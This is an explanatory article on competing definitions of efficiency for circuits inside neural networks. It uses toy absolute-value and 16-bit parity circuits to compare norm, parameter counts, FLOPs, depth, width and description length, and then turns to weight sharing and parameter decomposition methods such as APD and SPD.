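# Competing definitions of efficiency for circuits inside neural networks

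## What is a circuit in a neural network, and how can its cost be counted?

Circuit efficiency is the idea that some mechanisms inside a trained neural network do the same job at a lower cost than others. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Very different settings can fit the same examples equally well. Researchers often explain why a network ended up with one mechanism rather than another by saying that training favours the efficient one. But "efficient" has at least six meanings in this literature: small weights, few weights, little arithmetic, few steps in sequence, a narrow layer or a short description.

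### The parts of a network

The adjustable numbers are mostly *weights*. A unit (or neuron) multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is max(z, 0), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A *layer* is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel. Networks stack layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. A forward pass is one run through the network from input to output.

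Most current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the insides of networks, write layer number ℓ as

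h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the stream. Attn is the attention part, which moves information between tokens. h′ is the stream after attention has written to it. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary units that works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into *logits*, one raw score for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

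Training nudges the weights over and over, each time in the direction that lowers a *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers a low probability. *Weight decay* adds a pull towards zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a study of networks that switch late in training from memorising to generalising, write it as an extra term:

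total loss = loss on the data + α · ½‖θ‖²

θ is the list of all the weights, ‖θ‖ is the length of that list as a vector, and α sets the strength of the pull. The slope of the extra term for a single weight w is αw. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, each update therefore multiplies every weight by (1 − ηα) and applies the correction from the data. A weight that does nothing for the data fades away.

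### What counts as a circuit

The usual definition of a circuit comes from graph theory. A network's whole computation can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. A circuit, in the wording that Barez and colleagues adopt, is a subgraph whose parts jointly produce some behaviour. Researchers choose how fine the graph should be, and some treat an entire attention head as one node.

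*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a fine-grained definition. A node is a single neuron, or a single read or write of one residual-stream dimension, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one dimension and writes to one, therefore has three nodes and two edges. One of the paper's circuits, taken from a model trained on Python code, has 12 nodes and 9 edges and determines whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. One early neuron responds to any opening quote, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the position where the model predicts the closing quote.

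Varma and colleagues use "circuit" more narrowly, for mechanisms that run from inputs to logits, so each circuit is a complete classifier with its own loss and weight norm. They also point out that many circuits implement any given algorithm. A circuit is therefore the part of a network's computation that carries out one task or sub-task, from inputs to outputs, and its cost is a property of that part, not of the algorithm it implements.

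### Six measures

To illustrate the counting, we can use a toy network with one input x, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output that just adds up its weighted inputs. Two of the first-layer weights are 0.5, the other two are −0.5, and every weight in the later layers is 0.5. The first-layer units with positive weights are active when x is positive, and the other two are active when x is negative. In both cases the output is |x|, the absolute value of x.

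*Parameter norm* is the size of the weight vector, by default the square root of the sum of squared weights (the L2 norm): ‖θ‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²). The toy network has 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 weights, and the square of each is 0.25, so its norm is √6, or about 2.45. The norm has no unit beyond the scale of the weights. It also doesn't count the weights, since a hundred weights of 0.1 have the same norm as a single weight of 1.

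*Active parameters* are the weights that a circuit needs on a given input or task, measured as a simple count. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why a network does not use all its weights on every input. A ReLU unit may output zero, or a set of weights may read from directions in which the current activations have no component. In the toy network, any positive x makes two first-layer units output zero, so the two weights leading into them and the eight leading out are not needed. That leaves 14 active parameters on that input, although the whole task, which covers both positive and negative x, needs all 24.

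*FLOPs* (floating-point operations) are the additions and multiplications in one run. The toy network performs 24 multiplications and 15 additions, for a total of 39. For transformers, *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) uses the standard estimate of about 2N operations per token in a forward pass, where N is the number of weights outside the embedding tables. This counts roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight.

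*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Counting layers is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a normalisation step is a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a linear one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead use a rule from complexity theory. One step may combine two numbers (by adding, multiplying or taking the larger, for instance) or apply a piecewise smooth function to a single number. A sum of n numbers then takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the additions can run in parallel as a tree. For a network of the toy's shape, they count 2 steps in the first layer (multiply, ReLU), 4 in the second (multiply, two rounds of addition, ReLU) and 3 at the output, for a total of 9. At maximum input length, the same method gives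 an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 language model they examine, which has about 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 steps, about 2.6 times as many, for the largest, which has 27 billion.

*Width* is the number of units or dimensions that a circuit occupies in one layer. For the toy network it is 4. In networks with a residual stream, the word can refer to either of two numbers. Jacot (2026) distinguishes them in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* as w, the number of ReLU units inside a block, and d, the dimension of the stream that the blocks read from and write to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

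*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a network or function, and it depends on the code used. At 16 bits per weight, the toy network takes 384 bits. If the code already fixes the layout and the magnitude 0.5, only the signs have to be sent, which takes 24 bits. For networks that are mostly zeros, Gao and colleagues estimate that recording which weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. If a thousand weights out of a million are nonzero, recording their positions takes about 20,000 bits, and their values take additional bits. Listing all million weights at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits.

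The limiting case is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function on a fixed universal machine. No algorithm can calculate it in general. One narrower version, used in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), counts only the bits in the weight components used on a given forward pass. Bushnaq and colleagues, who work on the same approach, acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that no principled general measure of the computation's description length exists yet.

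### Three distinctions

The toy network is a wasteful way to compute an absolute value. Two ReLU units can compute the same function by adding max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0).

| Measure | Unit | 24-weight network | 4-weight network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | scale of the weights | 2.45 | 2 |
| Active parameters, for one positive x | weights | 14 | 2 |
| FLOPs | operations | 39 | 5 |
| Serial depth | steps | 9 | 4 |
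| Width | units | 4 | 2 |
| Description length, at 16 bits per weight | bits | 384 | 64 |

The *cost of one particular circuit*, which depends on a network's weights, must be kept separate from the *minimum cost over all circuits for the same function*, which depends only on the function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define serial depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the function, among circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. (Without the size condition, a shallow circuit could compute almost any function by looking up answers in a giant table.) By their rules the depth of |x| is 1, because a single step may apply any piecewise smooth function of one number. The 9 and the 4 in the table are only upper bounds on it. Jacot's measure of circuit size is also a minimum over all circuits, and no known method for finding such minima does much better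 than brute force, so for real networks usually only upper bounds are known. A proof that a function has a low-cost circuit therefore doesn't show whether a trained network contains that circuit or a more costly one.

A circuit can also need less computation than the hardware performs. On a positive input the larger toy network needs 21 operations, but an ordinary program runs all 39, including multiplications by the zeros of the silent units. The gap grows with scale. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with as few as one weight in a thousand different from zero, and they report that this sparsity is hard to exploit because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large dense blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros break up. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the dense units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and everything else on the chip about 60 trillion. Similarly,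 if a circuit has computed its answer by layer 5 of a 50-layer network, the hardware still runs the other 45 layers. In a standard dense network, then, two circuits with very different needs can take the same amount of computation to run, and a saving that doesn't reduce that amount cannot explain why training would produce one rather than the other.

The last distinction is between a preference that acts throughout training and a hard limit that matters only when a circuit reaches it. Weight decay is a preference because it shrinks every weight at every update, so a circuit with a slightly smaller norm always has a slight advantage on that term. The number of layers, by contrast, is a limit. In an eight-layer network, a circuit that needs three layers has no advantage over one that needs eight, but a circuit that needs nine cannot exist within a single forward pass. Gao and colleagues use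 both kinds of pressure on the number of components. During training, they cap the number of nonzero weights by zeroing all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after every update. They set this cap so low that it always binds, whereas a generous cap would not have affected which circuits formed. When they later prune the trained model to the circuit for one task, they apply a preference by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for every remaining node.

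### Shared dimensions and shared weights

A whole network may well run out of width even if no single circuit does. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their outputs. The proposed way around this is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features or circuits than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so that they overlap and interfere a little. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons. If the hypothesis is right, a circuit's width need not be a whole number of dimensions used by that circuit alone.

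A *looped network* instead shares weights over time by applying the same layers repeatedly, so computational depth grows while the parameters stay fixed (*How to Loop Your Transformer*, 2026). *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) runs one stack of four layers 3, 6 or 12 times, which gives 12, 24 or 48 layer applications from the same number of weights, but it warns that 48 applications of shared layers are not equivalent to 48 separate layers. Each pass needs the result of the one before, so the passes cannot overlap, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) finds that R loops in a plain design multiply the running time by R. A weight inside the loop also requires about 2R operations per token, compared with 2 for a weight outside it.

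### Why the choice of measure matters

Looping can make the measures give very different results. A circuit that runs one small block fifty times has a low parameter norm and a short description, because these measures count the block once, but it has high FLOPs and serial depth, which count it fifty times. Jacot describes the same gap between Kolmogorov complexity and circuit size, which differ when a function takes far longer to run than to write down. A stored table of answers is the opposite case. It can be shallow and may need only a handful of weights on any one input, but it needs a great many weights to cover the whole task, and these take a great many bits to write down.

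"Training prefers efficient circuits" is therefore a different prediction under each measure. If efficiency means low serial depth, training should favour lookup tables. If it means short description length, training should favour compact procedures, even slow ones. Varma and colleagues make their claim testable by choosing one measure, the parameter norm needed to produce a given logit. Without a specified measure, the claim is very hard to refute, because whichever circuit training produces was probably the most efficient by some measure. The two absolute-value networks don't show this problem, because the smaller one is more efficient by every measure. The measures disagree on a task like parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones.

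## How can two circuits for the same task swap places when the measure changes?

A parity circuit returns 1 if its input has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Half of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs (32,768) have an odd number of ones. Parity is useful for comparing the efficiency of circuits because several circuits with very different structures compute it exactly, and each is regular enough that we can count its parts by hand.

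### Four circuits for the parity of 16 bits

The four circuits below use ReLU units and return exactly 0 or 1, so none of them can appear more efficient merely by producing a smaller output. A unit may have a *bias*, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum before applying the ReLU. The residual stream carries the input bits to every layer, and this does not count against a circuit's efficiency.

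The *lookup table* (A) has one unit for each odd string. Each unit has weight 1 on the bits that are one in its string, weight −1 on the bits that are zero, and a bias of 1 minus the number of ones in the string. Its sum is 1 when the input matches its string and 0 or less otherwise, so it is active only on that string. The output is the sum of all the units.

*Count and fold* (B) relies on the fact that parity depends only on s, the number of ones. It has 16 units, which all add up the same bits but have different biases:

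relu(s) − 2 relu(s−1) + 2 relu(s−2) − … − 2 relu(s−15)

The first unit makes the output rise as s goes from 0 to 1. At s = 1 the second unit switches on and changes the slope from +1 to −1. At s = 2 the third changes it back, and so on, so the output zigzags between 0 and 1. For three ones the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for four it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, use this formula as a building block for networks whose logic is known in advance. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) also contains a proof that one layer of N ReLU units is enough for the parity of N bits. A single unit cannot compute the parity of two or more bits. If it gave 0 for no ones and 1 for any single one, it would have to give at least 2 for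 two ones, because each additional one adds at least 1 to its sum.

The *tree* (C) uses XOR gates, which compute the parity of two bits. Each gate uses two units to compute relu(a+b) − 2 relu(a+b−1). Eight gates take the 16 bits in pairs, and further levels of four, two and one gates combine the results in pairs, for a total of 15 gates in four levels.

The *chain* (D) also has 15 XOR gates, but it keeps a running answer. The first gate combines the first two bits, the second combines that result with the third bit, and so on through the sixteenth bit. The gates can have separate weights, or all 15 steps can share one set, as in a looped network. The shared version needs a mechanism to bring the next bit to the gate at each step. A network that reads its input one bit at a time already does this, and the counts below exclude the mechanism.

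### The costs side by side

In the table, a multiply-add is one multiplication and the addition that follows it, or about two FLOPs. The active parameter count is the number of nonzero parameters attached to units with a positive output, averaged over all 65,536 inputs. The squared norm ranks circuits in the same order as the norm and is easier to add up unit by unit.

| Measure | Lookup table (A) | Count and fold (B) | Tree (C) | Chain (D) |
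|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers | 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Widest layer, in units | 32,768 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Multiply-adds | 557,056 | 272 | 90 | 90 |
| Nonzero parameters | 589,808 | 287 | 105 | 105 (7 if shared) |
| Active parameters, on average | 9 | 143 | 49 | 49 (at most 7 if shared) |
| Squared norm, biases included | about 2.29 million | 1,557 | 150 | 150 (10 if shared) |

Each unit of the lookup table has 16 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so its 32,768 units have 557,056 weights in total. All but 16 of the units also have a nonzero bias. The weights are all 1 or −1, so they contribute 557,056 to the squared norm, and the biases contribute the other 1.74 million. In the count-and-fold circuit, the squares add up to 256 for the incoming weights, 1,240 for the biases and 61 for the outgoing weights. The tree and the chain each have 15 XOR gates. Each gate has six weights and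 one bias, and their squares add up to 10.

Count and fold is better than the tree if efficiency means few layers, but worse if it means few operations, few parameters or a small norm. The tree and the chain with separate weights tie on those last three measures, but the tree is almost four times shallower and the chain is eight times narrower. The lookup table is the worst on most measures by a factor of thousands. Yet it ties for the fewest layers, and on an average input it needs fewer active parameters than any other circuit except the chain with shared weights. An odd string activates one unit with at most 18 parameters, and an even string activates none.

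This comparison depends on the residual stream carrying unused bits forward without extra units. In a plain stack of layers, each bit not yet used needs a unit in every layer to copy it forward. The chain's first layer would then hold 14 copying units and the two that compute, so its widest layer would have 16 units, the same as the tree's. The chain would need 105 copying units in total, while the tree would need none because it uses every bit in its first layer.

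The ranking can also reverse when the task gets slightly larger. For two bits, the lookup table is relu(a−b) + relu(b−a), with a squared norm of 6, while the XOR gate above has 10. At three bits the table and the tree tie at 20. At four bits the table has 56 and the tree has 30, and the table's squared norm then grows by a factor of roughly two or more with each added bit.

None of the four is the most efficient circuit possible. Ghoukasian and Kratsios describe one that scales the count down to s/16 and folds it repeatedly with a triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as its input reaches 1. If three bits are ones, for example, the value goes from 3/16 to 6/16, then 12/16, then 8/16, then 1. Their version has eight layers for 16 bits because it applies an extra ReLU after every fold. Removing the extra ReLUs changes nothing on these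 inputs and leaves four layers of two units each, with 46 multiply-adds, 50 nonzero parameters and a squared norm of about 87. This circuit matches or beats the tree on every row of the table. The tree's figures are therefore only upper bounds on what parity requires, and someone who had found only the tree in a trained network could easily mistake it for the optimum.

### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Another weakness of the squared norms in the table is that they depend on how the circuit is written down. For any positive c, relu(cz) = c·relu(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights w and bias b by c and dividing its outgoing weights v by c leaves its contribution to the network unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives this rule with the bias included.

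The norm does change. Let p be the length of the incoming weights and bias taken together as one vector, and q the length of the outgoing weights. After rescaling, the unit's squared norm is

c²p² + q²/c²

Since (cp − q/c)² cannot be negative, this sum is at least 2pq. It equals 2pq when cp = q/c, or equivalently when c² = q/p. The minimum squared norm of a ReLU unit is therefore twice the product of its incoming and outgoing norms, and at the minimum its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. In *PathProx*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this equality the Neural Balance Theorem and prove that it holds for every such unit in a network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights for the function it computes.

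For the last unit of count and fold, the incoming weights are sixteen 1s, the bias is −15 and the outgoing weight is −2. Its incoming norm is √241, or about 15.5, so its squared norm is 241 + 4 = 245. The best value of c is about 0.36. This turns the incoming weights into 0.36, the bias into −5.4 and the outgoing weight into −5.6, and the squared norm falls to about 62. Doing the same for all 16 units gives

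2·4·1 + the sum over k = 1 to 15 of 2·√(16 + k²)·2 ≈ 562

Rescaling therefore lowers count and fold's score from 1,557 to about 562, although the circuit still computes the same function with the same number of weights, layers and operations. The tree's score falls only from 150 to about 146, because its gates were nearly balanced already. Count and fold scored about ten times as high as the tree before rescaling, and scores less than four times as high after it. The lookup table's score falls to about 533,000.

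Rescaling can also make a circuit look arbitrarily bad. Multiplying the incoming side of count and fold's last unit by 100 instead gives that unit alone a squared norm of 2.41 million, more than the whole unscaled lookup table. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) points out more generally that one function has parameter settings of arbitrarily large norm. A fair comparison has to use the minimum norm over all rescaled versions, as *Path-SGD* (2015) recommended. Weight decay also favors smaller norms. The 2026 paper proves that as the strength of weight decay shrinks to zero, the best solutions approach parameter settings with the smallest norm for their function.

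*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) shows that sharing weights ties together the scaling factors of different copies, since the copies must still have equal weights after rescaling. The shared chain can still be rescaled optimally, because every copy of the gate has the same best factor, and its squared norm falls from 10 to about 9.8. If the best factor differed between steps, the shared circuit would have to use a compromise between them.

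Whether to count biases is a matter of convention. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) applies weight decay to all parameters, including biases, whereas the cost in *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) excludes them. The choice greatly affects count and fold, whose units differ only in their biases and outgoing weights. Leaving biases out of the cost reduces its squared norm before rescaling from 1,557 to 317, and the tree's from 150 to 135. The tree's squared norm is still smaller, but by a factor of about two instead of ten.

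You can't predict which circuit training will produce from even a carefully computed norm. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with one layer of 1,000 ReLU units and weight decay on the parity of three hidden bits among 40. After the networks had learned the rule, six units were enough to reproduce the predictions in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. A lookup table for three bits takes eight units, and Merrill and colleagues also construct a trimmed version with six, so they suspect that the networks had learned something like a table, though the only evidence for this is the number of units. The smallest known circuit, which uses the sum of the bits, needs only four units, and none of the runs produced it. By the 2pq formula, its squared norm is 18, against about 42 for the eight-unit table.

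For long strings, training may find no parity circuit at all. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that a one-layer ReLU network can compute the parity of m bits with m + 1 units and a norm of at most 6m^1.5. It also proves that gradient descent with random noise, started from ordinary random weights, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with m to make any real progress. The proof is for large m and a particular loss, so it doesn't settle the 16-bit case. It does show that the training signal can be too weak to lead to a circuit even when that circuit is small and has modest weights.

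### Why description length behaves differently

At 16 bits per nonzero parameter, a plain list of the parameters takes about 9.4 million bits for the lookup table, 4,592 for count and fold, 1,680 for the tree and 112 for the shared chain. Storing the positions of the weights would take additional bits. These figures are the parameter counts multiplied by 16, so they give the same ranking.

A code that allows programs gives a very different result. A program of a few lines can generate the whole lookup table by going through all 16-bit strings and, for each one with an odd number of ones, adding a unit with the weights and bias described above. Changing one number makes the same program work for 20 or 30 bits. The programs that generate the other three circuits are also a few lines long. Under this code the four circuits have almost the same description length, although one of them has thousands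 of times as many weights as the others. Kolmogorov complexity cannot separate them at all, because all four compute the same function.

Now suppose a coin flip decides the answer for each of the 65,536 strings. A network can store these answers in the same way, with one unit for each string whose answer is 1. It will have about 32,768 units in one layer, about 557,000 multiply-adds and a squared norm of about 2.29 million. By every measure in the table, it's practically identical to the parity table. But describing its answers almost certainly takes about 65,536 bits, one for each answer. There are 2^65,536 ways to fill in the answers, and fewer than 2^65,526 programs are shorter than 65,526 bits, so fewer than one random table in a thousand has a program that short.

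The number of parts in a circuit sets an upper limit on its description length. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay about favouring programs that run fast, calls the number of logic gates a type of description length, since listing the gates is one way to specify the circuit. A circuit with few gates therefore has a short description, but so does the parity table, which has an enormous number of units.

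### Reuse of weights

The two versions of the chain differ only in whether they reuse weights. Both perform the same 15 XORs in the same order, using 90 multiply-adds and 15 layers. Sharing weights cuts the number of parameters from 105 to 7 and the squared norm from 150 to 10. With longer inputs, the shared chain does more work without storing more weights. For 1,000 bits, it would need 999 steps but still have only 7 parameters.

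Reuse can also let a circuit handle inputs outside its original range. The shared chain can process a seventeenth bit by running once more, but the chain with separate weights ends after its fifteenth gate. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives this as an objection to choosing programs by speed alone. That choice favors loops written out in full, which fail on any case that needs more rounds than they contain.

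In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), running a three-block transformer language model twice lowered its loss by 0.057 nats (a unit of prediction error) compared with running it once. A plain six-layer model, with twice as many blocks but the same FLOPs as the looped model, lowered the loss by 0.161. Looping achieved 35 per cent of the gain from real depth without adding parameters, but it had no advantage at equal FLOPs. The looped model is therefore more efficient when memory is scarce and less efficient when computing time is. These were small models trained on about 2 billion tokens, so the exact percentage may not hold for large ones.

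A trained loop also need not resemble the minimal circuit. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses one transformer layer that runs n times on a string of n bits, the same schedule as the shared chain. The layer has a hidden dimension of 256 and an MLP dimension of 1,024, which in a standard design comes to nearly 800,000 weights, compared with seven in the hand-built gate. Training supervises only the final answer, not the partial parities along the way, so nothing in that set-up forces the layer to keep a running answer as the chain does.

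Two networks can reuse their layers the same number of times but in a different order. *How to Loop Your Transformer* points out that a network can repeat its whole stack of layers several times, or repeat each layer several times before moving on to the next. The two designs have the same stored parameters and the same number of layer evaluations but perform different computations, so two circuits that are equal on both measures aren't necessarily the same.

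### Parallel against serial work

The tree and the chain do the same amount of work and differ only in its timing. XOR gives the same result however its inputs are grouped, so eight gates can run at once or one after another. Timing almost entirely determines depth and width, but it doesn't affect the number of operations or weights. A designer with many processors would choose the tree, and one with little room for intermediate results would choose the chain.

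Count and fold belongs to the same family as the two-input tree. Ghoukasian and Kratsios show that XOR gates with more inputs give a shallower tree, and a single 16-input gate is count and fold. Four-input gates give an intermediate circuit with two layers, 100 multiply-adds and a squared norm of 215. This circuit has half as many layers as the two-input tree, about a tenth more operations and a somewhat larger norm. Going from two layers to one increases both operations and norm much more, to 272 multiply-adds and a squared norm of 1,557.

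A parity circuit is easy to make shallow because parity depends only on the sum of the input bits. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, construct functions of n bits that a ReLU network of constant width can compute with n + 1 layers. Any network that computes them exactly with d layers and width w must satisfy w^d ≥ C·2^n for some constant C. With 100 bits and five layers, the width would have to be around a million, depending on C. A narrow circuit for such a function therefore can't be made shallow without becoming impractically wide. This result requires exact outputs, and Krishnan and Mossel note that a shallow circuit of moderate size can compute even an extremely precise approximation.

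The unit of depth also matters. A ReLU layer sums all its inputs, so counting layers adds no extra depth for a sum of 32,768 numbers. Under the finer rule of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where one step combines only two numbers, count and fold needs at most 12 steps, the lookup table 23, the tree 24 and the chain 90. *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that a strong enough penalty on depth or running time leads to a lookup table that memorises everything. A reader objected in the comments that finding one entry among n takes a depth of about log n, so the penalty would favour any circuit shallower than that. The 16-bit example supports the objection, at least for this way of building a table. The choice of basic operations matters too. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves that a transformer needs at least two layers for parity, although one layer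 of ReLU units suffices for any fixed number of bits.

### Spreading against concentrating weight

Spreading a circuit's computation over many weights increases the number of weights but decreases the sum of their squares. Suppose the residual stream holds 100 copies of the same bit. A unit receives the same signal whether it reads one copy with a weight of 1 or all 100 copies with a weight of 0.01 each. The first option uses one weight, with a squared norm of 1. The second uses 100 weights, with a combined squared norm of 0.01. The first is therefore 100 times better by parameter count but 100 times worse by squared norm.

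Splitting whole units, by contrast, doesn't change the squared norm. If we replace one ReLU unit with m identical copies and divide all the weights and the bias of each copy by √m, each copy contributes 1/m of the original output and has 1/m of the original squared norm, so both totals stay the same. If each of the 16 units in count and fold became 100 such copies, the circuit would have 1,600 units and 28,700 nonzero parameters but exactly the same squared norm, so the norm doesn't depend on width in this case.

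This is compatible with a result from Yang and colleagues, who show that weight decay has solutions with few active units. Their argument starts from the product 2pq. At the balanced setting, the penalty on a unit grows in proportion to the size of its contribution, as it does under a penalty on absolute values, and penalties of that kind tend to set small, unneeded contributions to exactly zero. Weight decay can therefore remove a unit whose contribution doesn't justify its penalty, even though the total penalty is the same whether one unit or 100 identical ones make a given contribution. Yang and colleagues also observe that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom reaches the sparse solutions.

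With more than two layers, splitting is no longer neutral. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) studies networks made of parallel L-layer subnetworks. It shows that limiting the squared norm is equivalent to limiting the sum of the subnetworks' output factors, each raised to the power 2/L. For two layers the power is 1, and splitting a subnetwork into equal parts leaves the total unchanged. For four layers the power is ½, and splitting it into 100 equal parts makes the total ten times as large. Weight decay favours spreading a signal over many input weights, but it can therefore also favour concentrating a deep computation in a few subnetworks.

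## How can the cost of one circuit be separated from the rest of the network?

Each of the four parity circuits was the only circuit in its network, so we could find its cost by counting parts. A trained network contains many circuits, and a single weight may be part of several. Anyone who claims that training kept one circuit because it had a lower cost than another therefore has to decide how much of the network's total cost to assign to each.

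### Shared weights and the cross term

Suppose a network has only two weights, and its weight vector is the sum of a vector a for one circuit and a vector b for another. The squared norm of the sum is

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b

where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. Let a = (2, 1), and compare three possible versions of b. All of these vectors have a squared norm of 5.

| b | Network a + b | Cross term 2a·b | Squared norm of the network | Saving from removing b |
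|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| (1, −2) | (3, −1) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| (−2, 1) | (0, 2) | −6 | 4 | −1 |

Suppose two circuits add their weight vectors a and b, with a = (2, 1), and cost is measured by the squared norm. When b = (1, 2), the circuits need weights of the same sign, and their combined cost is 18, although each has a cost of 5 alone. When b = (−2, 1), the circuits partly cancel, and removing b would raise the network's squared norm from 4 to 5, so b has a negative cost if we measure it by removal. Of these examples, only b = (1, −2), which is perpendicular to a, gives each circuit an unambiguous cost of 5. Splitting the cross term 2a·b equally always makes the two costs add up to the total, but each circuit's cost then depends on the rest of the network. Weight decay acts only on the sum a + b, so its effect on one circuit's weights also depends on the other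 circuit.

Counting weights instead of squaring them leads to a similar problem. Suppose two circuits need 10 weights each and share 4, so the network has 16. Assigning the shared weights to both circuits gives each 10, for a total of 20, which is more than the network contains. Assigning them to neither gives each 6 and leaves out the 4 shared weights. Assigning them to only one gives 10 and 6, which adds up to 16, but the choice of circuit is arbitrary.

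Suppose a circuit needs ten weights by itself but shares four of them with another task, so dropping it would save the network only six. The choice between these two counts can change which circuit looks more efficient. A rival circuit with eight unshared weights is smaller in total, but if the network already has the four shared weights, the rival adds eight weights and the ten-weight circuit adds only six.

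All this assumes we know a and b, but a trained network contains only their sum. The vector (3, 3) could be (2, 1) + (1, 2), (3, 0) + (0, 3), or the sum of any of infinitely many other pairs. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to choose the split by a rule.

### Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes the weight vector θ* of a trained network as a sum of components P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, with values near zero wherever the component does nothing. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold that fact, even if it involves neurons in several layers. Removing this component should change the network's output only on inputs that require the fact.

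APD keeps the original network fixed and trains the components with three losses. The faithfulness loss requires the components to add up to the original weights:

L_faithfulness = mean over all weights of (θ* − Σ P_c)²

The minimality loss requires a few components to be enough for each input x. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output, keeps the k most influential ones and adds them up to get a weight vector κ(x). It then runs the network with κ(x) alone and measures the difference D between the two outputs:

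L_minimality = D(f(x; θ*), f(x; κ(x)))

The simplicity loss concerns the rank of each component's matrices, which is the number of independent directions a matrix reads from. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. APD instead penalises the singular values λ, which are the strengths of a matrix along its independent directions:

L_simplicity = sum of λ^p over the active components, with p between 0 and 1

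Without this last loss, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two perfectly.

The tests used small networks for which the researchers roughly knew the right answer. One network squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, using a matrix with one column per feature. APD found one component for each column, pointing in almost exactly the right direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but about 11 per cent too short. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could find at most two pieces, because the matrix has rank two. The five circuits share the two-dimensional space without sharing any weights, because each uses its own column. The squared norms of the five true columns therefore add up exactly to the squared norm of the matrix.

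A second network computes 100 functions of the form x + max(x, 0), one for each input, with only 50 ReLU units. APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if the relevant ones stayed, but changed it greatly if they were removed. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 units were spread over two layers.

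APD has two practical drawbacks: every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to choose k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A small auxiliary network predicts the *causal importance* g of every subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

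m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact. One with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full, and the output should stay the same whatever the combination. The total loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_recon + β₂L_layerwise + β₃ Σ g^p

L_recon measures how much the masks change the output, and L_layerwise does the same with masks in one layer at a time. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, so the auxiliary network can't assign high importance to everything.

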